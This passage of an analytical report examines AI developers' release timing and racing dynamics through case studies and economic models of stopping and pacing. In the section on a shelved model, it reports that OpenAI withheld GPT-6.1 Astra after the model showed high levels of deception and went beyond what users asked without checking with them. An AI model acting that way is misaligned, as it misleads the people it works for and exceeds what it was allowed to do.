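So the forecasters expected other developers to react to the date of a launch. Nobody can check that prediction, because OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months. The system card gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and OpenAI calls the method experimental.

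OpenAI adds that it had learned the limits of quiet publicity from recent launches, especially when a new capability is easy to use. The description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI doesn't name it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a modest "research preview" while still preparing GPT-4. Google declared a "Code Red", as Goldman (2025) recalls, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

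ChatGPT's release resembles the first visible sale in a clock game. Many of OpenAI's customers were already using the model behind it, so rivals learned less about the technology from its success than about public demand for a chatbot. The release caused alarm inside Google, but that doesn't show that Google released Bard earlier than it otherwise would have. To count Bard as a hurried release, we would need to know when, if ever, Google had previously planned to launch a chatbot.

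### A promise to hurry after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost less. Some technology and energy shares fell sharply on the news, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and added, "We will pull up some releases" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*).

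This statement ties a developer's release dates to a rival's move more directly than any other in these cases, but it is vague, because Altman named no model and no date. He went on to write that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research roadmap, as Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Fortune (2025) reported the release of o3 on 16 April, eleven weeks after the post, but without seeing OpenAI's earlier plan, nobody can tell whether that was sooner than intended.

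Altman also had a reason to promise faster releases even if no plan had changed, because investors were wondering whether DeepSeek had caught up.

A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A change in how OpenAI releases models, rather than when, could matter more for safety than releasing a model a few weeks sooner, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

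### OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, which released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

A press report before the launch said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

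OpenAI disputes that the code red determined the release date. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, as saying that the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so, as Kahn points out, OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

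This rules out OpenAI having built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, but OpenAI could still have launched a finished model earlier than planned. If the original date was in December, the launch moved by 20 days at most. There is no sign that OpenAI skipped safety tests to launch earlier. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, and Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols.

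GPT-5.2 is the best candidate for a hurried release, but the evidence that OpenAI changed the date comes from unnamed sources, and a named executive, Simo, contradicts them. Simo had an obvious reason to play down any hurry, and employees who wanted more time may have blamed the competition for a date OpenAI would have chosen anyway.

As part of the code red, Altman also postponed several other projects, including advertising, so that more staff and computing power could go into ChatGPT. A rival's release can therefore delay some launches while it hastens others.

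### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026) reports that Anthropic was first.

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Suppose again that each company releases twelve models a year on random working days, at random times within the same three-hour window. The chance that a particular rival launches within ten minutes of a given release is about 1 in 190. If both companies always launch at the same hour, the chance rises to about 1 in 21.

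OODA Loop describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. It also mentions a common cause: both companies were about to run advertisements during the Super Bowl that Sunday. OpenAI's advertisement was for its Codex app, released the Monday before, so OpenAI had reason to launch a new coding model that week whatever Anthropic did.

Even if one company did time its announcement because of the other's, this would not show that it released a model early. Moving an announcement by minutes or hours may decide who gets the headlines, but it hardly affects how much testing the model has had. A release would count as hurried only if the company had brought its date forward by days or weeks, and we can't tell that from the coincidence.

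### Anthropic's four-month hold

Some companies have delayed releasing a model even though they expected the delay to hurt them. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company waited until it had stronger safeguards against people misusing the models for hacking. In October he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

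How much of its lead Anthropic lost depends on when a rival caught up, which a list of the models that rivals released between February and June would not show. Two later dates give a rough idea:

- On 1 September, OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cybersecurity risk. It was the first OpenAI model at that level.
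- In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

If Astra was the first to catch up, Anthropic's June release gave it a lead of about three months, and a February release would have given it about seven. If GLM-5.3 was first, the leads are about four months and eight. But OpenAI's scale and Anthropic's comparison measure different things, and another rival may have caught up sooner, which would fit Amodei's more modest "several-month" lead.

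The hold lasted about 17 weeks, within the range that Landolt and colleagues calculated for the best head start, given their assumed cost of delay.

By Amodei's account, the company accepted the hold for the sake of safety, even though waiting cost it money from the start. That doesn't look like waiting in a clock game, where players wait to earn more.

A large lead also makes it easier to wait, because no rival is likely to release an equally good model next week. We can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have waited four months if a rival had been two weeks behind. Amodei was also defending the company against a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and had good reason to stress how much it had given up by being cautious.

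### The model that OpenAI shelved

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the two-week pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and observers expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After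 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If the newspaper hadn't found out, outsiders might never have learned of it. Other companies may have shelved models without anyone noticing, so the public record probably undercounts cases of restraint.

Shelving the model showed that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release for safety reasons during intense competition. But this was a mild test, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Skipping a release sets a company back much less when it releases a model every few weeks than it did when releases were months apart. A harder test would be whether a company shelves its only answer to a rival's much better model.

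### Models that staff think too dangerous to release

Two months later, Mills (2026) described a more general reluctance in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

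An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits first.

The employees' explanation for the stock of powerful, unreleased models amounts, in clock-game terms, to doubt that the turning point has come. Some doubt that it ever will. A company that shares this view isn't timing its release, so the stock alone doesn't show that each company is waiting for the best moment.

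Unreleased models can also affect rivals. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that relied on an unreleased version of Claude. Every competitor could infer from the proof how capable Anthropic's internal models had become. Players in the clock games described earlier reveal what they know only by moving, but AI companies can also reveal it by publishing a result, so rivals may speed up before any model is released.

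### Rules that depend on what rivals do

If developers had written down that they would follow a rival, we wouldn't need to guess their motives. Some come close to saying this in their safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will require.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows for the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

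1. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The clause covers safeguards rather than release dates, although weaker safeguards would usually allow an earlier release. It permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but doesn't require it to, and applies only if the rival was careless. Gemini 3 would not have triggered it merely by being better than ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever uses the clause. When it launched GPT-5.2, the company said it had kept to its safety protocols.

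The third condition becomes easier to meet as more companies release models. Suppose that each poorly protected model gives an attacker an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The first release then adds 50 percentage points to the attacker's overall chance, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. Each company can truthfully say that it adds less risk than the one before, even though the total reaches 87.5 per cent. If later companies consider only the risk they add, the third or fourth release might meet a condition that the second failed.

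If every developer had the same clause, the fourth condition would keep any of them from dropping to the first mover's level, but all of them could end up just above it.

The clause could even discourage a careless first release, because the first mover would expect OpenAI to respond and shorten the lead. That works only if rivals believe OpenAI would use the clause.

The clause may not last long. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, though it still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it classified Astra in September. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*: the framework doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. If they are right, OpenAI doesn't need the clause to respond to a rival.

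Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific, noting that some safeguards do little good unless all developers adopt them and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on what others did. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these passages may no longer apply.

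Those two provisions could apply before a rival had released anything, whereas OpenAI's applies only afterward. Anthropic's could apply when a rival was close to a threshold, and Google DeepMind's when others failed to adopt the same protections. A company that relaxes its safeguards because it expects a rival to move is closer to preempting that rival than to following it.

By contrast, OpenAI promised in its older Charter, which the GPT-4 system card quotes, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the two texts together, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful leader but might relax its own standards in response to a careless one.

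These provisions remove one obstacle to following a careless rival, because a company can do so without breaking its own policy, but none of them requires a company to follow the first mover.

### What the cases show about delay, following and slots

In three of the cases we know roughly how long a company had a model before releasing it: at least six months for GPT-4, several weeks for GPT-5.2 and four months for Mythos. The delay in a clock game starts only when a company privately learns that releasing is now worthwhile, so these periods don't measure it. The companies say they spent the time making GPT-4 and Mythos safe enough to release, and customers were still testing GPT-5.2.

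Competition may have shortened this preparation over time. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Such a gradual acceleration would be hard to see in individual launch dates. But OpenAI also automated more of its tests and began to improve its models in smaller, more frequent steps, and either change could shorten a review without pressure from rivals.

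There is some evidence that AI companies follow their rivals. Altman publicly promised to bring releases forward, and OpenAI may have brought GPT-5.2 forward by up to 20 days. Google reorganised its priorities after ChatGPT, as OpenAI did after Gemini 3. But in each case one company reacted to one rival, and a cascade needs at least a third company that moves because the second did. Google's reaction to ChatGPT and OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 could be part of the same cascade, but they are three years apart, and too much else happened in between to treat the second as a result of the first.

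The evidence on slots is clearer and counts against the clock game. If only a few releases could succeed, early movers should have shut others out, but the lead in reasoning models changed hands repeatedly in early 2025. In February, Anthropic was first to offer a model that could switch between quick answers and longer reasoning. In March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o3-mini on many tests, and in April OpenAI claimed the lead with o3 and o4-mini.

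Gemini 3 did less damage to ChatGPT than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Within about three weeks of being overtaken, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported that it matched or beat human experts on 70.9 per cent of tasks in OpenAI's own test of professional work, compared with 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Amodei's account of Mythos suggests that a company loses a little of its lead each week it waits. A player in a clock game instead loses all her gains from waiting at once, when rivals take the last slot. A company with a shrinking lead has a reason to hurry from the day its model is ready, and it doesn't need a private signal to know that.

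## When the move to be coordinated is stopping

AI companies may also have to decide when to stop building more powerful models. Each may think the technology is becoming too dangerous but carry on because it expects its rivals to, much as traders hold an asset they know is overpriced. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

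Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and work out how far two such rivals would go.

### Nobody wants to stop first

A developer that stops is still exposed to a disaster caused by one that continues, whereas a trader who sells in time is safe from the crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster that ruins them all. The combined risk is 9.6 per cent a year. If one developer stops, it gives up the profits from further progress and still faces a risk of 7.8 per cent.

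This reverses the preemption motive. A trader who expects the others to sell in period 160 wants to sell in 159. A developer that expects its rivals to stop in June would rather stop in July, when its technology will be slightly better than theirs and it will have seen them stop. If it stops in May, it falls behind and has to hope that they follow.

Developers also don't compete for slots, because one developer's stop doesn't use up another's chance to stop. A disaster would hit early and late stoppers alike. Stopping is therefore not a clock game. It is closer to Morris's problem of workers whose effort is worthwhile only while everyone works.

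Private signals could still cause delay, because a developer that discovers a danger may not know whether its rivals have discovered it too. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out by assuming that both firms know how large the risk is.

### How far two rivals go

In the basic version, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart, and each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate λ depends only on the more advanced firm's level of technology. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

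Write π(x, y) for a firm's profit when its own technology has reached x and its rival's has reached y. If both have developed for a time t and the rival stops there, the remaining firm should stop too once

∂ log π(x, t)/∂x ≤ λ(x), at x = t.

The left side is the percentage rate at which further progress raises its profit. The right side is the chance that it loses everything. The sell-out condition of the bubble model has the same form when the interest rate is zero and a crash would destroy the entire price.

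In any equilibrium, the race ends no later than the first date at which this condition holds. Suppose both firms reach that date and A stops. B sees this and is now the only firm creating the risk. Continuing is no longer worthwhile for B, so it stops too. A can foresee that its own stop will end the race. The same argument works with more than two firms.

The same condition, with the rival's technology set to zero, also gives a floor. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm to stop therefore goes at least as far as it would if its rival had made no progress. Within these bounds, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different dates before it. They can't stop together before the ceiling, because each would rather continue alone for a while after the other stops.

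In one of the paper's examples, two firms choose how much to produce, the market sets the price, and better technology lowers production costs. We can take the unit of time as a year. Costs start at 1 and fall to e^(−t) after t years, the highest price any buyer would pay is 5, and the hazard rate is 0.5 a year. The ceiling solves

4e^(−t) / (5 − e^(−t)) = 0.5,

which gives 0.588 years, or about seven months. For the floor, the denominator is 6 − 2e^(−t), and the answer is 0.511 years, or about six months. The chance of a disaster on the way is 22.5 per cent at the floor and 25.5 per cent at the ceiling.

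The bounds are close together, but neither is close to what would be best for the two firms jointly, because each firm's progress also lowers the other's profit. Once we include this effect, progress by both raises profits at a rate of only 2e^(−t)/(5 − e^(−t)), which equals the hazard rate at the start and then falls below it. So two firms that could commit to a common stopping date would never begin. If they race to the ceiling and survive, each earns 23 per cent more than at the start, but after allowing for the risk of disaster, their expected profit is 8 per cent lower than if they had stayed where they were.

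So perfect transparency ensures that the race here ends, but doesn't stop it from going on too long. These figures count only the firms' profits and leave out any harm to other people.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then let a firm learn of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Their example assumes a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a disaster hazard rate of 1 a year, so the average wait for a disaster would be one year. Each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent a year. With these numbers, the ceiling is at the very start, so each firm would like to stop immediately if the other does too.

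The table shows what each course of play is worth to one firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit. Any delay lasts one year on average.

| Course of play | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 6.9 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 4.7 |
| Both race for ever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

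Stopping second is worth more than stopping first, so past the ceiling the game becomes a war of attrition. If the average delay is only a month, stopping second is worth 9.6 and stopping first 9.1, so a firm gains little by holding out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

If news is slow enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium. Write r for the discount rate, and α and β for the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's. Stopping first then beats an endless race only if news arrives at a rate above

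rα / (λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 a year here, or an average delay of 15 years. This is a surprisingly lenient limit. With a 15-year delay, the rival has only a 6 per cent chance of finding out before the disaster. But survival is worth so much more than the race that even this small chance justifies stopping. Slower news doesn't make a race inevitable, because stopping together at once is still an equilibrium.

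### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

The 15-year limit depends on each firm being certain that the other will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. If news takes two years on average, the example has three zones:

- Below 8.7 per cent, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both firms are in fact rational.
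- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may all stop immediately or may never stop. Neither is willing to go first, but each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same moment.
- Above 17.4 per cent, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. An endless race between two rational firms is still possible, but its probability is limited. If each gives the other an even chance of being rational, it is at most 4.4 per cent.

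Faster news makes it easier to stop first but harder to stop together. Suppose trust is 8.3 per cent and any rational firm is due to stop today. A firm can stop as planned or keep going until it hears that its rival has stopped.

There is a 91.7 per cent chance that the rival never stops. In that case, stopping costs the firm 0.44 years' profit compared with racing on, so the expected cost is 0.40. If the rival does stop, a firm that waited for confirmation has run an unnecessary risk of disaster, which costs it 5.6 years' profit when news takes 40 months and 3.1 when it takes 12. With an 8.3 per cent chance of this, the expected costs of waiting are 0.46 and 0.26. So the firm stops as planned when news takes 40 months. When news takes 12 months, the firm and its rival both wait for confirmation, and neither stops.

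| Average delay in news | Outcome with 8.3 per cent trust |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| Between 6.7 and 28 months | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than 6.7 months | A firm may be willing to stop first |

Even with a delay below 6.7 months, the improvement is modest. When trust is this low, the probability that two rational firms race for ever can still be as high as 90 per cent with a six-month delay, and 30 per cent with no delay.

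Firms need less trust in each other to stop when the race is more dangerous. With a one-year delay and a hazard rate of 1 a year, a firm will stop first if it believes its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to be rational. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, because a firm that stops alone gives up more when racing is less dangerous.

All of this assumes that stopping removes the danger. If the technology that firms have already built stays dangerous, they face the current risk whether or not they stop, and only a further increase can deter them. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose". The right side of the stopping condition becomes λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises, so a severe but constant hazard never leads firms to stop.

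### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help.

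Firms in this model can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it whenever they like. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If both firms pause there, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

Two simple patterns of behaviour are possible. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level advance along the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead, the other races to close the gap, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it catch up.

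For one set of the paper's numbers, we can take the unit of time as a decade and convert the rates to years. The discount rate is then 30 per cent a year. A year of a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by about 20 per cent, a year of its rival's lowers it by about 10 per cent, and safety moves at half the firms' maximum speed. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

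(1 − g)(α − β) = 5 per cent and (1 − g)α = 10 per cent.

Racing and permanent pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is between the two cut-offs. The lower cut-off is the extra growth in profit when both firms race instead of pacing. Below it, racing is better for both and they can't sustain permanent pacing. The upper cut-off is the extra growth in profit for a firm that races alone. Above it, the racing pattern is no longer an equilibrium.

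At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, pacing is worth 4.0 years' profit to each firm and racing only 3.45. But a firm can't get the higher value if it slows down and its rival doesn't. If a leader one year ahead slows to the pace of safety until its racing rival catches up, it gains two safe years but loses its lead. If it then starts racing again, the whole plan is worth 3.40, slightly less than racing from the start.

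Firms can also try to pace too late. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to wait for safety before they can pace, and the danger continues while they wait. At a 9 per cent hazard, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 15 months. Otherwise they keep racing, although both would have preferred to pace from the start.

Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers both cut-offs. If safety advances at three quarters of the firms' maximum speed instead of half, the cut-offs fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, and a 9 per cent hazard rules out the racing pattern.

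### Hidden progress

A company's strongest models are often internal, and rivals see them only later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability earns profit, creates risk and is visible to the rival. Both firms plan to pace, and each threatens to race forever if it sees that the other hasn't paced.

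A firm that secretly races during a lag L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. It keeps that lead afterwards, because both then move at full speed. For a constant hazard, the value of this deviation is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing, which is 4. With the numbers above, the longest lag that permits pacing is:

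| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

The companies held GPT-4 for at least six months and Mythos for about four. By these numbers, a six-month lag would make pacing impossible at a hazard of 5.5 per cent but not at 6 per cent. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down.

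Faster visibility can hurt in *Racing to Ruin* but always helps in this later model, mainly because neither firm here suspects that its rival would never slow down. Neither therefore needs to wait for proof before slowing down itself. The threat also differs, because the option to restart lets a firm punish a rival for racing but makes its pause less convincing than a permanent stop.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. But if two companies distrust each other as deeply as those in the earlier example, the evaluators could make things worse unless they shorten the lag a great deal.

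### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Their commitments are voluntary and include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

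The accord itself had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (SpaceX has taken xAI's place in the list):

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
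| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) |

If the companies announce their appointments, it will be common knowledge which of them have hired an auditor, but not how fast each is developing its models or what would make it stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

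In a clock game, a deadline that everyone knows would make each player try to move just before it. The accord's dates for appointments and standards shouldn't have this effect, because nobody gains by hiring an auditor a day before a rival. Companies in the middle zone of trust would need a shared date to stop together, but the accord doesn't set one.

If a company hadn't announced an auditor by 31 December, others would notice within days. A poor audit could stay hidden much longer, since the auditors have no deadline to finish. Speeding up research wouldn't break any of these commitments.

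If one company missed a deadline, the others would lose little, because none of them has slowed down. The main damage would be to trust. Suppose a company thinks its rival has an 8.3 per cent chance of being rational, as above. It expects a rational rival to keep a promise to hire an auditor with a probability of 95 per cent. Because hiring an auditor is cheap, it expects even a rival that would never stop to do so with a probability of 80 per cent. Keeping the promise would therefore be only weak evidence that the rival is rational, raising the chance to 9.7 per cent, while breaking it would be stronger evidence that the rival is not, lowering the chance to 2.2 per cent.

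The government's task force has told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It could do more to turn these private warnings into common knowledge by sharing the reports with all the companies together, so that each would know its rivals had seen the same evidence of danger.

### Common limits on capability

A November 2026 proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closer to the pacing pattern. Companies would adopt "common limits" on their models, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026),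 replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and assessed how well loss would work as a limit.

Publishing these curves makes each company's past progress common knowledge, which companies rarely allow. But it doesn't yet give them a shared threshold for stopping. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in a summary of Kaplan's article.

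Loss is also a poor warning sign because it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, which should make it the better model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and keep racing to improve its models. Kaplan also warns that companies can shift their loss figures by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

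Anthropic instead wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. More measures make cheating harder, but they also leave more room for argument about whether a company has crossed the line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

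How soon a violation was discovered would depend on who could look inside the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers.

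An evaluator can therefore know about a violation long before rivals do. But if rivals trusted the evaluator, they wouldn't need the technical details, only a public statement of whether a company had crossed the limit. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so an arrangement like this seems possible.

A failed attempt at pacing could do lasting damage. In the example above, if one company holds back while another secretly races for ten months, the racer gains a lead worth five months of full-speed progress. If both then race, the frontier moves further above the safety threshold, and after about 15 months beyond it a new pause is no longer worth the wait. In the bubble model, by contrast, a failed joint attack doesn't change the date of the final crash, and the sellers buy back in.

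### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In a statement that both companies published (Anthropic, 2026), they say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

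This case is closer to a clock game than the other two, because two rivals made private discoveries, possibly at different times. The announcement makes it common knowledge that the weaknesses exist and that models from at least two companies can find such weaknesses. It doesn't give the methods or the exact dates of discovery. The gap between those dates would have been a rare direct measurement of how much time passes between one AI company receiving a signal and another receiving it.

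Because the companies announced together, neither had to worry that the other would get the credit or set the terms of disclosure. But they didn't agree to stop looking. According to the statement, slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and "American labs are not the only research labs". Firms in the low-trust zone reason the same way, because they expect that at least one rival will never stop.

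The companies did promise to restrict access to the findings and to strengthen safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks. If either company published an attack, everyone would know immediately. Outsiders can also test the safeguards on commercial models and see which encryption a public website uses. They can't check internal models or who has access to the findings, so a violation could stay hidden until someone leaked it or exploited a weakness.

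Such a leak would be hard to undo, because nobody can make attackers forget a method. Even from the vague announcement, other laboratories can infer that a search is likely to succeed, much as uninformed holders infer from the first visible sale that the turning point has come. But here defenders heard the same news and already had replacement standards to move to. The longer they take to switch, the more time other laboratories have to find the weaknesses themselves.
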